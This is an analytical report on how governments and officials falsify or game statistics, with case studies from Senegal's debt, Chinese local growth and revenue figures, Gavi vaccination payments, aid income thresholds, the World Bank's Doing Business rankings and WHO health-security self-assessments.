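A different body, the International Monetary Fund, judged Senegal's deficit while also lending the country money. In June 2023 the Fund approved a programme of loans worth about $1.8 billion. Senegal agreed to cut its deficit to 3 percent of GDP by 2025, the ceiling set by the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose members share a currency. The union also has a debt ceiling of 70 percent of GDP.

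Senegal's new government took office in April 2024 and announced in September that its predecessor had understated both the deficit and the debt. The Court of Auditors largely confirmed this in February 2025. It put the debt at the end of 2023 at 99.7 percent of GDP, against the 74.4 percent previously reported, and that year's deficit at 12.3 percent instead of 4.9. It also found bank loans that had bypassed the normal budget process. The former president, Macky Sall, rejected the accusation of falsification. The IMF stopped paying out under the programme while it examined the figures.

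In Senegal, as in Greece, the true figures emerged after a change of government, and the new ministers gained by making their predecessors look bad. But Senegal's auditors examined the accounts before others had to rely on the new figures, whereas in October 2009 Greece's finance ministry had only replaced one set of its own figures with another.

Senegal's false figures did not meet the ceilings either. The reported deficit of 4.9 percent and debt of 74.4 percent were close enough to suggest that the country was moving toward compliance. Lenders that pay in instalments often accept that, and in practice the EU did too. A government in this position gains from any figure that shows progress, so its reported figures need not cluster at the limit.

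## Growth targets and official promotion in China

Local leaders in China usually have a growth target and compete with leaders of neighbouring places. Officials one level up decide promotions partly on economic results, and the office that reports those results depends on the local leader for its budget. Whereas a single ministry in Greece could falsify the national deficit, Chinese growth figures start with thousands of local governments, and national statisticians have to decide how far to trust the data they receive.

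### Targets and promotions

China has five levels of government: the centre, provinces, prefectures, counties and townships. Each December the Communist Party and the central government hold a conference to set the national growth target for the coming year. According to Lv and colleagues, provinces and prefectures then choose their own targets with the national one in mind. They announce these targets to their local congresses early in the new year.

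Before the economic reforms that began in 1978, an official's career depended mainly on political conformity. The reforms gave local leaders control over much of the economy and made them answerable for its performance. Lv and colleagues review research showing that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted, and less likely to lose their posts, when their economies did well. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Hsieh, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports that the party's 1998 evaluation rules included the speed of economic development, the growth of fiscal revenue and living standards among the criteria for judging officials.

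Promotion depends on more than growth. *Juking the Stats?* (Wallace, 2014) notes that political connections, education and revenue collection may matter more at the highest levels. But officials still have a motive to exaggerate growth as long as a higher figure helps somewhat.

Local leaders also have the means to falsify statistics. Local statistics offices are formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments fund them and decide whom to promote. The head of the national bureau ranks well below the party secretaries of the most important provinces and cities, some of whom sit in the Politburo.

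In a comment published with Hsieh and colleagues' paper, the economist Wei Xiong points out that exaggerating output loses a province money even if nobody discovers it, because a province that reports more output owes the centre more of its tax revenue. Suppose a province produces 100, collects 20 in tax and has to send the centre 10 percent of the output it reports. It keeps 10 if it reports truthfully and only 9 if it reports 110. Xiong argues that the leaders who care most about promotion will accept this loss. He adds that some observers think fast-growing provinces such as Guangdong under-report, which saves them tax and lets them hold back some output to report the following year.

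### The grain harvests of the Great Leap Forward

Chinese officials falsified output long before anyone judged them by GDP. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly raise farm and factory production, and local officials claimed huge grain harvests to please the leadership. The state took its usual share of the reported harvest. If a district grew 100 tons of grain, reported 200 and owed 30 percent, it had to hand over 60 tons, which left 40 to eat instead of 70.

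According to Wallace, the famine that followed killed roughly thirty million people. Xiong notes that China exported large amounts of grain in 1959 and 1960, when the famine had already spread across the country, and that the central government sent no relief for the first two years. Along with the false reports, the Great Leap's transfer of farm workers into industry contributed to the famine. Xiong thinks the reports may have encouraged this transfer too, because a country with record harvests would seem to need fewer farmers.

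### Growth just above the target

Lv and colleagues compared the growth that provinces and prefectures reported for 2002 to 2015 with their growth targets. Prefectures narrowly met or beat their targets 171 times and narrowly missed them 36 times. For provinces, the counts were 39 and 11.

If equal numbers of reports would otherwise have fallen just below and just above target, prefectures exaggerated growth to reach their targets in about 68 reports. That is a small number for more than 300 prefectures over 14 years. Most prefectures beat their targets by a wider margin, and this test cannot detect exaggeration among them.

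Bunching at a growth target can also have causes other than falsification. Governments choose their own targets, so most may meet them because they chose easy ones. But easy targets are unlikely to explain a sharp drop in the number of prefectures reporting growth just below the target, because nobody can predict a prefecture's growth to a fraction of a percentage point in January, when targets are set.

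Lv and colleagues argue similarly that honest effort does not explain the gap below the target, because better performance would move the whole distribution upwards and leave no gap. This is right if every prefecture works a little harder all year. But prefectures that see in October that they will fall slightly short can bring forward road projects, which would leave the same gap.

They therefore tried to separate real growth from growth on paper. They used changes in electricity use, freight and bank lending to predict each place's growth, and treated the rest as growth on paper. The jump at the target was strong in the paper part and weaker in the real part, so governments probably both raised real growth and falsified figures. The paper part also includes real growth that the indicators miss, such as a boom in tourism. But such growth would be unlikely to cluster just above the target,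 so falsification remains the more likely explanation for much of the jump.

The jump was larger where governors had been in office longer or lacked connections to higher officials. In an earlier draft of the study, the jump was also larger in 2008–12, when the economy was slowing, than in 2002–07. A slowdown would have this effect if it left more places just short of their targets.

### Growth in years when leaders change

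In 2007 Li Keqiang, then party secretary of Liaoning province and later China's premier, said that GDP figures were "man-made". According to a leaked American diplomatic cable that Wallace quotes, Li preferred data on electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans. Railways charge for cargo by weight and banks charge interest on loans, so both have reasons of their own to keep accurate records.

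Li's indicators are only partly independent measures. Lv and colleagues think some local officials have pushed banks to lend, in which case a loan figure may be accurate and still be a poor guide to growth.

Wallace used electricity data to look for falsification in provincial GDP figures. He reasoned that a governor who exaggerates GDP growth has little reason to exaggerate electricity use as well, since few people read that figure. He also expected the pressure to exaggerate to be greatest when a province changes its leaders, because an outgoing governor wants a promotion and a new one wants to make a good start. He therefore subtracted electricity growth from reported GDP growth in 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, and compared years in which the governor or the party secretary changed with other years.

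In years of leadership change, GDP growth rose by about one percentage point relative to electricity growth, after controlling for industrial growth, income per person, the size of the service sector, and differences between provinces and between years. In quarterly data for 2001 to 2008, the difference was between 1 and about 1.5 points. An increase of that size could turn an average province into one of the fastest-growing in the country.

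Reported GDP growth also fell relative to electricity growth after a change of leader, from an average of 0.5 percentage points below it in the year of the change to 2.9 points below in the year just after. New leaders may have stopped the exaggeration, or reported a poor first year that would be easy to improve on.

Electricity is an imperfect check because some kinds of growth need little extra power. If governors spend heavily on services and construction before they leave, some of the extra growth is real. Wallace tested for both and the effect remained, though he accepts that a real political cycle could explain part of it. The timing of leadership changes is also not random. If the central government tends to promote governors after good years, and growth in some of those years came from sectors that use little electricity, the same pattern would appear without falsification. The effect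 is an average over many provinces, so it does not identify which ones falsified their figures.

In *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, Jiang and Wallace (2017) used a machine-learning method to estimate a plausible growth rate for each Chinese city they studied, then subtracted it from the official rate. Cities exaggerated growth less where higher-level leaders had strong informal networks, which Jiang and Wallace interpret as a second source of information about actual conditions. In Ryazan, according to Gorlizki, close ties between officials made a large fraud possible. The two findings are compatible because personal ties probably help a superior who wants accurate information just as much as one who is complicit in the fraud.

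### How much national statisticians cut

The National Bureau of Statistics knows that provinces exaggerate their figures, so it calculates a separate national total instead of adding them up. It combines the same surveys with economic censuses and records such as land sales and vehicle registrations.

Hsieh and colleagues compared China's national GDP figure with the sum of the provincial figures. In the mid-1990s the provincial sum was 4 to 6 percent lower than the national figure. It rose above the national figure after 2003 and was about 5 percent higher from 2006. Almost all the difference was in industrial output and investment, and hardly any was in consumption.

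Some of this gap may come from double counting rather than falsification, because two provinces can claim the same output. But double counting does not readily explain why the gap changed direction within a few years. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the 1998 evaluation rules intensified competition between local governments.

Nove's argument about equal cheating implies that a steady exaggeration of 5 percent would not distort growth. But Hsieh and colleagues argue that the provinces exaggerated more and more after 2008 while the bureau kept cutting about 5 percent, so the extra exaggeration passed into the national figures.

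Hsieh and colleagues rely mainly on value-added tax data. Most of the revenue went to the central government, so local governments had little reason to overstate it, and a computer network that cross-checks buyers against sellers made evasion difficult. The tax collected from industry fell from 12.9 percent of industry's reported value added (the value firms add to the materials they buy) in 2007 to 9.3 percent in 2016. When Hsieh and colleagues assumed that value added in industry, construction and trade grew in line with the tax, they estimated that national growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year below the official rate.

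They also used a second method, estimating how provincial output before 2008 was related to measures such as electricity use, rail cargo, trade and night-time light recorded by satellite, then using that relationship to predict output in later years. In another comment published with the paper, the economist David Dollar compared the results of the two methods. For the second, he used a version without the tax and satellite data, since the satellite series ended in 2013.

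| Method | Overstatement of growth, 2010–11 | 2012–16 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-added tax | 3.3 points a year | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Electricity, rail cargo and trade | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

These are nominal growth rates, not adjusted for inflation. The methods disagree almost entirely about 2010 and 2011, just after the financial crisis. Dollar questioned the tax data for those years because the government had restored exemptions for some exports in 2008. Hsieh and colleagues had adjusted for tax refunds to exporters, but exempt goods are never taxed, so there is no refund to adjust for. Dollar concluded that the robust finding was an overstatement of about one percentage point a year, and thought the second method was probably easier to defend.

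Over seven years, an overstatement of 1.8 points a year makes the economy look about 12 percent too large by 2016, while 0.6 points makes it look about 4 percent too large. The second method's estimate may be too low because it assumes that the figures before 2008 were accurate. If provinces were already exaggerating then, the method measures only the increase in exaggeration.

Both methods showed that by 2015 reported industrial output was at least 5 percent too high in the same ten provinces of the northeast and the interior, including Liaoning and Guangxi. Figures from the large coastal provinces, such as Guangdong and Zhejiang, looked fairly accurate. All of these provinces worked under the same national evaluation system, so that system alone cannot explain why some exaggerated more than others.

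The bureau has never published its corrections province by province. Xiong thinks the bureau may not want to embarrass powerful provincial leaders. If so, it removes most or all of the exaggeration from the national total without embarrassing the leader responsible.

### Too high, or too smooth?

The national bureau may have its own reasons to adjust figures, since the government announces a growth target every year and Xiong thinks the bureau may be reluctant to report a result far below it. For 2023, China reported growth of 5.2 percent, which met the target. Il Post's *Quanto fidarsi, e non fidarsi, dei dati economici della Cina* (2026) reports that as the economy has slowed, suspicion has grown that the central government is manipulating data too.

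National statisticians could also smooth the figures without raising them on average. Suppose growth over three years is actually 10, 4 and 7 percent, and they report 8, 6 and 7. The average is 7 percent either way, but the drop in the second year shrinks from 6 percentage points to 2.

In *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?* (2016), Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and Miao Liu used household budgets to test whether official figures smoothed out changes in growth and inflation. As households get richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on basic foods such as grain. The economists compared how budgets changed over time with how they differed between poorer and richer households in the same year to estimate how fast real spending had grown. They concluded that official figures had understated growth in the 1990s, when inflation was low, and overstated it in the 2000s.

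Smoothing can look like a permanent upward bias. If growth falls for good from 10 to 7 percent and the bureau lowers its figure by half a point a year, it will overstate growth for five years even if it never intended to exaggerate the total. The economist Jason Furman raised this problem in discussing Hsieh and colleagues' paper, which studied years of slowing growth.

Research from the Federal Reserve system has been more favorable to the official numbers. In *Is China Fudging Its Figures?* (2015), John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel used other countries' records of their exports to China as an independent measure of economic activity. They found that China's official GDP figures became more informative about economic activity after 2008, which is when Hsieh and colleagues think they became less accurate. Both could be right, because a growth figure that is one percentage point too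 high every year can still rise and fall at the right times.

Studies using satellite data disagree about whether official figures overstate China's growth. In *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017), Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used night lights to decide how much weight to give different Chinese indicators, and their results were consistent with growth above the official rate. A participant in the discussion of Hsieh and colleagues' paper pointed out that another night-lights study, by Yingyao Hu and Jiaxiong Yao, found about twice as much overstatement as Hsieh and colleagues did. Services make up more than half of the economy and are hard to measure, so the official figures may also leave some of them out.

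The evidence that provinces and prefectures exaggerate is therefore much stronger than the evidence that national statisticians falsify. National growth in 2012–16 was probably overstated by about a percentage point, but the national statistics bureau may have just corrected the provinces' figures too little. The bureau has also discouraged others from checking its figures. Eswar Prasad, an economist who used to work on China, recalled a former senior official who presented his own estimate of GDP to the government. Two weeks later the bureau wrote to tell him that no other institution could legally collect GDP data.

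### Liaoning's confession, and fish that nobody caught

In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted to the provincial congress that local governments there had falsified fiscal figures between 2011 and 2014. Li Keqiang had called GDP figures "man-made" in the same province ten years earlier. Tianjin and Inner Mongolia later made similar admissions.

These admissions are strong evidence of falsification, but the stated amounts are less reliable. Xiong notes that the admissions typically came after previous leaders had fallen in corruption cases and helped the new leaders obtain larger payments from the central government, so the new leaders may have exaggerated how much was false. Greek and Senegalese ministers had a similar reason to make their predecessors' accounts look bad.

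The confessions also covered tax revenue. If local governments inflated tax receipts as well as output, a method that uses tax receipts to check output will underestimate how much output was exaggerated.

Exaggerated local output can also end up in international data. In *Systematic distortions in world fisheries catch trends* (2001), Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly used a statistical model to estimate how much fish China's waters should yield, given the catch in comparable seas. For 1999 the model gave about 5.5 million tonnes, while China had reported about 10.1 million. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which compiles the world's catch statistics from its members' reports, had used the Chinese figures, and the world's catch therefore appeared to rise through the 1990s. Using their own estimates for China instead, Watson and Pauly found that the world's catch had been falling since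 the late 1980s.

Watson and Pauly pointed out that the Chinese officials who monitored production were also responsible for increasing it. Their model of expected catches cannot show intent, and fleets can catch more than expected for a few years by depleting the stock. But overfishing could not easily sustain a gap of almost half the reported catch for long. Because China was the largest fishing nation, its false figures were enough to reverse the trend in reported world catches.

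### The campaign of 2026

China's leaders have openly discussed false local statistics for years. *中国观察：地方换届 整顿领导干部* (Ji 2026) reports that in December 2025 the party leader, Xi Jinping, complained of "watered" numbers and construction projects that had started only on paper. Xi also criticised the habit of raising targets at each level of government. If the centre asks for 5 percent growth, a province may promise 6, its prefectures 7 and their counties 8. Counties therefore face the hardest targets with the fewest means of meeting them.

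An official notice in January 2026 described how this pressure led to false statistics in the southwestern province of Yunnan. SBS's *돈 써서 순위 높이고 통계 조작까지…중, '지방 성과 경쟁' 비판* reports that the province ranked its 129 counties every quarter on measures such as growth in industrial output and investment. In Shuangjiang county, 34 industrial firms reported 3.5 billion yuan of false output between 2022 and 2024. In Shuangbai county, falsified records for 284 investment projects added more than 4 billion yuan of investment that never took place.

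Both counties were competing in a ranking, and nothing in the notice suggests that they were aiming at a particular number, so a search for bunching might have missed them.

The same notice criticised Haicheng, a city in Liaoning, for paying 4.98 million yuan in consulting fees to an organisation that ranks China's top 100 counties. Haicheng gamed the ranking this way, and its rank on the supposedly objective indicators then rose from 118th to 91st.

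In late February 2026 the party began a campaign to teach officials a "correct view of political performance". It concentrated on leaders at county level and above, according to ECNS's *CPC launches education campaign to promote sound performance mindset* (2026). The campaign was meant to get officials to make lasting improvements in people's lives instead of chasing quick results that look impressive. False statistics were one of its subjects, along with wasteful building projects, pollution and hidden debt.

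### Nanning's circulating money

On 28 June the campaign's working group and the party's discipline commission publicised three cases. The clearest example of a false statistic came from Nanning, the capital of Guangxi. The city had inflated its 2024 fiscal revenue by 2.83 billion yuan, about $417 million, as Wei (2026) reports in *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data*.

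In earlier years Nanning had given 15 plots of land to three city-owned companies, which had already used them for infrastructure and other public projects. In 2024 the city changed the price in the original allocation documents from zero to amounts between 840,000 and 500 million yuan, according to CCTV News' *中央通报政绩观偏差问题，3地被点名* (2026). The companies paid these "fees" out of their own funds. The finance department recorded the money as revenue and then returned it to the companies as compensation for land.

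The same money could then circulate again, and for one plot it did so as many as 18 times. If the fee were 100 million yuan, 18 rounds would produce 1.8 billion yuan of recorded revenue, though the company would never need more than 100 million at any one time.

The scheme resembles the sham potato sales of Ovruch. Because real money moved each time, an auditor who checked the revenue against bank statements would have found every payment. To discover the fraud, the auditor would have had to trace where the money went next, or ask why companies were paying for land they had received free years before.

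This was falsification because the city altered old documents to create revenue that it knew it would return. The notice does not give Nanning's revenue target, so we cannot tell whether 2.83 billion yuan was the amount the city needed to reach it. Caixin's *Nanning Inflated Fiscal Revenue by $417 Million Through Land-Fee Scheme* (2026) links the scheme to heavy pressure to meet economic targets when a long property slump had eliminated much of cities' income from land.

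In the second case, which concerned hidden debt, Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, told higher authorities in December 2024 that two of its financing companies had paid off all the debts they had taken on for the local government. They had not, and 738 million yuan of those debts were new ones that the rules prohibited. Reporting a debt of zero is falsification, just as reporting nonexistent revenue is. The case also shows that the better-off coastal regions, whose output figures look fairly sound, may still misreport something else.

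In the third case, a district of Jiuquan in Gansu obtained 55.95 million yuan of central government bond money by describing a landscaped park as flood-control works. This was a false application for funds and did not require falsifying any official statistic.

### Tougher penalties, familiar rewards

The penalties for falsifying statistics have become tougher, at least on paper. The Statistics Law forbids officials to alter figures or order others to falsify them, and those who do can face disciplinary sanctions. In January 2024 Reuters reported that new party rules provided for warnings and expulsion for officials responsible for data violations. The statistics bureau promised to find and punish offenders, but admitted that fabrication had persisted despite years of measures against it. (China has also taken some data collection out of local hands.)

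The risk officials run by falsifying statistics is less clear. The June notice on Nanning, Xiaoshan and Jiuquan names no official and mentions no punishment. When the authorities have named people, the charges have mostly concerned offences other than falsification. Xinhua's *Sacrificing environment for economic growth, official draws scrutiny* (2026) describes five officials whom the discipline commission named that month for offences such as tolerating polluting factories, reckless redevelopment and illegal financing. In September the commission publicised the case of Huang Guilin, a former party secretary of Fuquan, who had already lost his post and his party membership. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *接连公布落马官员政绩工程 中国官方释放严查信号*, he had spent billions of yuan on a new town while large areas of the existing city stood unused.

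These penalties might discourage waste, but an official tempted to invent 2 billion yuan of revenue learns little from them about the chance of being caught. Campaigns are also temporary. The party declared this one basically complete in August, and Soviet managers saw the trials of 1946–47 fade within a year.

The leadership has at least identified the problem with how officials are rewarded. Lianhe Zaobao's *习近平强调树立重实干重实绩的选人用人导向* reports that Xi warned in an April article of a vicious circle in which officials produce the figures that get them promoted. In August he called for evaluating officials differently from place to place, supervising statistics more closely, and promoting officials who achieve concrete results.

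The evaluation of officials has also broadened beyond GDP. Ma Liang of Peking University, interviewed in Malawi24's *From growth targets to people-centered governance* (2026), says that social and environmental indicators now carry more weight, and that governments are judged by how well they respond to complaints on a public hotline. If each indicator counts for less, officials gain less from falsifying any one of them. But officials also have more figures to falsify, and a local government may be able to influence a satisfaction rate as easily as it influenced GDP.

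So far, the penalties have clearly changed more than the rewards, and the basic arrangement has survived. Superiors still choose whom to promote and want results, and local governments still supply much of the evidence. The published accounts of the campaign do not give new weights for promotion decisions or show that officials with modest but honest figures have started to win promotion. Yunnan was still ranking counties by growth in the period its notice covers. In November, after the campaign had ended, Vice-Premier He Lifeng wrote in *推动干部树立和践行正确政绩观* (He, 2026) that some officials were still rushing for quick results and adding hidden debt in violation of the rules.

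Provinces, cities, counties and townships are due to change their leaders before the party congress in 2027, which will be a difficult test of the reliability of their growth figures. Wallace estimates that in the 2000s, provinces overstated their growth by about one percentage point in years when their leaders changed.

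## Scores, payments and self-assessments run by international bodies

International bodies pay, rank and grade the states that report to them, but they can't dismiss a government the way the Chinese leadership can dismiss a mayor who invents revenue. They also can't search a government's offices, and many of them depend on the same governments for money. Usually the most they can do is stop paying or publish a bad score.

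| Arrangement | What a favourable figure brings | Who produces the figure | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavi's vaccination payments | $20 for each additional child | The government | Household surveys, which did not affect the payment |
| Income limits for cheap loans | Continued access to the loans | Mostly the government | Indirect signs, such as night-time light |
| The World Bank's Doing Business ranking | Prestige | The Bank's own staff | No routine outside audit |
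| Health-security self-assessment | No direct reward | The government | Voluntary external evaluation since 2016 |

### Twenty dollars a child

Gavi is an alliance of governments, UN agencies and donors that pays for vaccines in poor countries. From 2000 it also paid governments $20 for each additional child reported to have had three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3). Governments took the numbers from their own administrative records.

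Gavi paid only for increases in the number of children reported as vaccinated, so a government gained little by overstating its figures by the same percentage every year, but much more by raising that percentage. Suppose a country vaccinates 100,000 children one year and 110,000 the next. If it reports honestly, it earns $200,000. If it overstates both years by 10 percent, it reports 110,000 and 121,000 and earns $220,000. If the overstatement grows from 10 to 20 percent, it reports 110,000 and 132,000 and earns $440,000.

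*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared official vaccination coverage in 193 countries with household surveys, in which interviewers ask families about their children's vaccinations. The 51 countries that received Gavi's payments had reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children by 2006. The survey-based estimate was 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid $290 million, but at $20 per additional child, the survey estimate would have justified about $150 million.

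According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), 39 of the 51 countries overstated the increase in childhood immunization coverage, 16 of them by more than double, while eight understated it. Official coverage in Niger and Mali was almost 100 percent, but survey estimates were closer to 50 percent.

Surveys also contain errors. In its reply, Gavi pointed out that household surveys tend to give lower coverage than the estimates of the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, perhaps because mothers have to remember if, when and how often their children had injections. Two surveys that *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists for Pakistan's 2012 estimate also differed, with one finding coverage of 65 percent and the other 81 percent. About half of the vaccinations counted in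 the lower survey were based on the family's account rather than a vaccination card.

Sampling can also lower survey estimates. The United Nations University describes six experiments with surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in Africa. The gap between survey estimates and official records shrank by 42 percent on average when the people surveyed were more representative of the country. That result concerns a different vaccine and mostly different age groups, so it can't simply be applied to infants.

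Even so, survey error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Surveys would have to miss almost half of 13.9 million additional vaccinated children to count only 7.4 million. Even the top of the uncertainty range is a third below the reported increase.

The timing is better evidence that the payments mattered. Lim and colleagues found in a regression that the gap between official and survey coverage was significantly larger when a country was in the payment scheme, after allowing for permanent differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries in the same year. If mothers in Mali are consistently forgetful, the gap there will be large every year, but their forgetfulness doesn't explain why it would grow when the payments start.

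A trend confined to poor countries would still mislead the regression, because those were the countries Gavi paid. There is some sign of such a trend. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, finds that official vaccination figures have become increasingly over-optimistic in the past few decades, especially in the poorest countries. In more recent data, official figures for other vaccines are also inflated about as much as those for DTP3, including in countries eligible for Gavi's support, although the payment scheme had counted only DTP3. This weakens the case that ministries falsified DTP3 figures for money, but doesn't refute it, because a clinic that invents a child's visit will probably record all the injections due that day.

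The surveys don't show who knew the official figures were wrong. Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, distinguish governments that misreport to donors from governments that are misled by their own clinics and schools. They give the vaccination payments as an example of misreporting to donors, and primary education as an example of governments being misled. Official enrolment moved away from survey estimates after schools began to receive a government grant for each pupil instead of charging fees, which gave headteachers a reason to invent pupils. A ministry could then pass on the false total in good faith.

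Stephen Lim, quoted by the University of Washington, was more cautious about the vaccination figures. He said the reasons for the gap were unknown and might include poor records or pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets. The eight countries that understated their progress gave up money they had earned, and a contributor to a Center for Global Development discussion argued that they do not fit a model of clever, greedy bureaucrats. Bad records would produce errors in both directions, but 39 overstatements against eight understatements is too lopsided for carelessness alone, unless the surveys were consistently too low.

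Gavi suspended the payments while experts examined the data, and noted that nobody had found misuse of the funds. It also defended its original choice, saying that the board had wanted timely figures and had not wanted to build a second system alongside the governments' own. The payment scheme no longer existed by 2014, when *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (McQueston, 2014) discussed Gavi's new approach to checking data.

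### Staying poor on paper

Gavi's payments rose with every child reported, whereas other aid depends on whether a country's income is above or below a threshold. Lenders group countries by income and give the poorer groups cheaper loans. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017) point out in *Does it pay to be poor?* that some governments, especially those that depend on aid, may therefore prefer to report a lower national income. They call this "aid-seeking data management".

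As with the deficit limit for joining the euro, a country either qualifies for the reward or gets nothing. But here it has to keep qualifying, so a government can't delay its promotion to a richer group for long without a large falsification. If the limit is $1,300 a head, income grows by 3 percent a year and a country has just reached the limit, understating income by 5 percent keeps it eligible for less than two years. After five years its true income is about $1,507 a head, and it would have to hide $207, or 14 percent, to stay eligible.

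A government that wants to keep its reported national income low may not need to falsify anything. Statistical offices periodically revise national income to include industries that the old figures missed, and postponing such a revision keeps the reported figure low. This is a form of gaming, though the government is still following its published method.

Bunching of reported incomes just under the cutoff for aid would be hard to interpret, because the same government usually also wants to show voters and investors that the economy is growing. A finance minister has to decide which audience matters more, and a country that receives little aid has no reason to favor the lender. Only some countries therefore have a motive to understate income, and the motive alone does not establish how many of them do.

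### A ranking changed at the World Bank

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries each year by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. Bank staff, not governments, compiled the scores from information provided by private-sector contributors, so a government could not raise its rank by submitting a better number. It had to reform its rules or persuade the people who did the scoring.

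In 2020 World Bank staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions of *Doing Business*. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed about 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. The Bank's board published the firm's findings in September 2021 (World Bank, *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018*, 2021). *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the key weeks of October 2017, when the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about China's rank of 78.

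| Date in October 2017 | What happened, according to the investigators | China's rank |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Managers brief the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, on the final rankings | 85 |
| 16 | A leader of the scoring team approves the report for printing | 85 |
| 17–18 | Kim's aides ask for a trial calculation that adds Hong Kong's data | 70 |
| 18 | The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rules out Hong Kong's data for political reasons and asks for a trial using the better of Beijing and Shanghai | – |
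| 19 | The senior director reports that this would also raise other countries and proposes publishing the real figures; team leaders then look for data points to change | – |
| 31 | The Bank publishes the report | 78 |

The team changed three data points, on starting a business, the legal rights of lenders and paying taxes. Together, the changes raised China's score by less than one point out of 100, which moved it up seven places because many countries in the middle of the ranking had nearly the same score.

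The team chose changes it could defend. For example, experts disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law on secured loans, and the team had at first declined to give China full credit for it. The team had already applied its method and approved the result when it went back to look for doubtful points that would raise China's rank. Full credit might have been an honest judgement if the team had given it at the start. Machen and colleagues concluded that staff made changes they knew to be improper. This is falsification by the definitions used here, though an outsider who saw only the published scores could not have told it from an ordinary revision.

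The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes. They concluded that Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov had pressed for specific changes. Djankov denied any role in revising the report, and Georgieva denied asking him to get involved. By 2021 she was head of the International Monetary Fund. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* quotes her as disagreeing "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her. The Fund's board reviewed the matter and kept her in her post. The investigators also said their report did not imply improper conduct by Chinese officials, who had a legitimate interest in their country's rank.

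The 2020 edition involved different countries and probably different motives. A draft ranked Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia as the second. According to the investigators, Djankov told the team to get Jordan out of first place. A staff member went to Jordan to check its reforms and found the data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. One change, to the time needed to comply with a new sales tax, also altered the United Arab Emirates' figures because its tax was similar.

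Djankov suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the people who supplied the data. An internal check confirmed most of the country's reforms, but the published report left out three of them, which lowered its score by nearly two points and took it off the list of top improvers. Djankov maintained that leaving them out was right. The team had no written rule against it, and several of the other practices that staff accused him of breaking had never been written down either.

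The ranking itself paid nothing, but the Bank needed China's support for its capital increase and sold advice to governments that wanted to improve their scores. Machen and colleagues warned that buying this advice could look like paying for a better rank. The scoring staff answered to managers who could deny them promotion if they refused to make changes, and some on short contracts feared for their right to remain in the United States.

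The episode also took a long time to become public. According to the Center for Global Development, the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, made accusations about Chile's scores in January 2018 and resigned 12 days later. The issue then drew little attention until the 2020 complaints. The World Bank paused the report that year and later ended it.

### States that grade their own defences against epidemics

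The International Health Regulations require states to maintain the means to detect and contain outbreaks, and to report every year on how well prepared they are. For years, states reported only by filling in a questionnaire about themselves. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, several review panels criticised this arrangement, and in 2016 the WHO introduced a voluntary external evaluation by a team of domestic and foreign experts.

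*Measuring Global Health Security* (Tsai and Katz, 2018) compared self-assessments with external evaluations for 32 countries and found the external scores consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower on a five-point scale. *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations* (Tsai and Turbat, 2020) found the same with 74 external evaluations. For disease surveillance, the average self-assessment in 2016 works out at 4.4 out of 5, compared with an average external score of 3.3. For health staff, the figures were 3.2 and 2.9. These comparisons are rough because the averages cover different sets of countries.

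*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) matches individual questions from self-assessments and external assessments of 93 states, using 108 pairs in which both were completed in the same year. On a 100-point scale, states scored themselves 13 points higher on average than the external teams did. The gap fell from 20 points in 2016–17 to 8 in 2018–20 and 6 in 2022–23, when 25 of the 28 matched questions showed no significant difference.

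States' self-assessments fell on every item between 2016 and 2017, and Tsai and Turbat suggest that pressure from the external evaluations may have been one reason. The fall does not by itself show that states had exaggerated before outsiders began to check, because the WHO was rewriting the forms at the same time. The early questionnaire recorded the percentage of listed measures that a state had in place, whereas the external evaluation assigned a level from 1 to 5. If a country has eight of ten measures but lacks a basic requirement for level 3, it can truthfully report 80 percent, which converts to level 4, and the external team can correctly place it at level 2. Later self-assessments also used levels, so part of the gap between self-assessments and external evaluations would have closed even if every state had always been honest.

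Tsai and Turbat tried to test for dishonesty more directly. They expected smaller gaps in countries with strong civil liberties, where journalists and citizens can check official claims. But civil liberties made no clear difference after they controlled for human development, a measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. The odds of a large gap were about three times as high for each step up in a country's level of human development. They attributed most of the gap to different interpretations of the questions. The link with development is also uncertain, because Bishowkarma and colleagues, using a longer run of data, found an average gap of 11 points in both high-income and low-income countries and the largest gap, 17 points, in lower-middle-income ones.

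The external scores are also an imperfect standard, because the evaluation starts from the country's own assessment and covers only countries that volunteer. Bishowkarma and colleagues, who all work for the WHO and so have some stake in its tools, acknowledge that studies found no clear link between either set of scores and how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. Closer agreement between the two scores is less useful if neither predicts how a country will fare in an epidemic.

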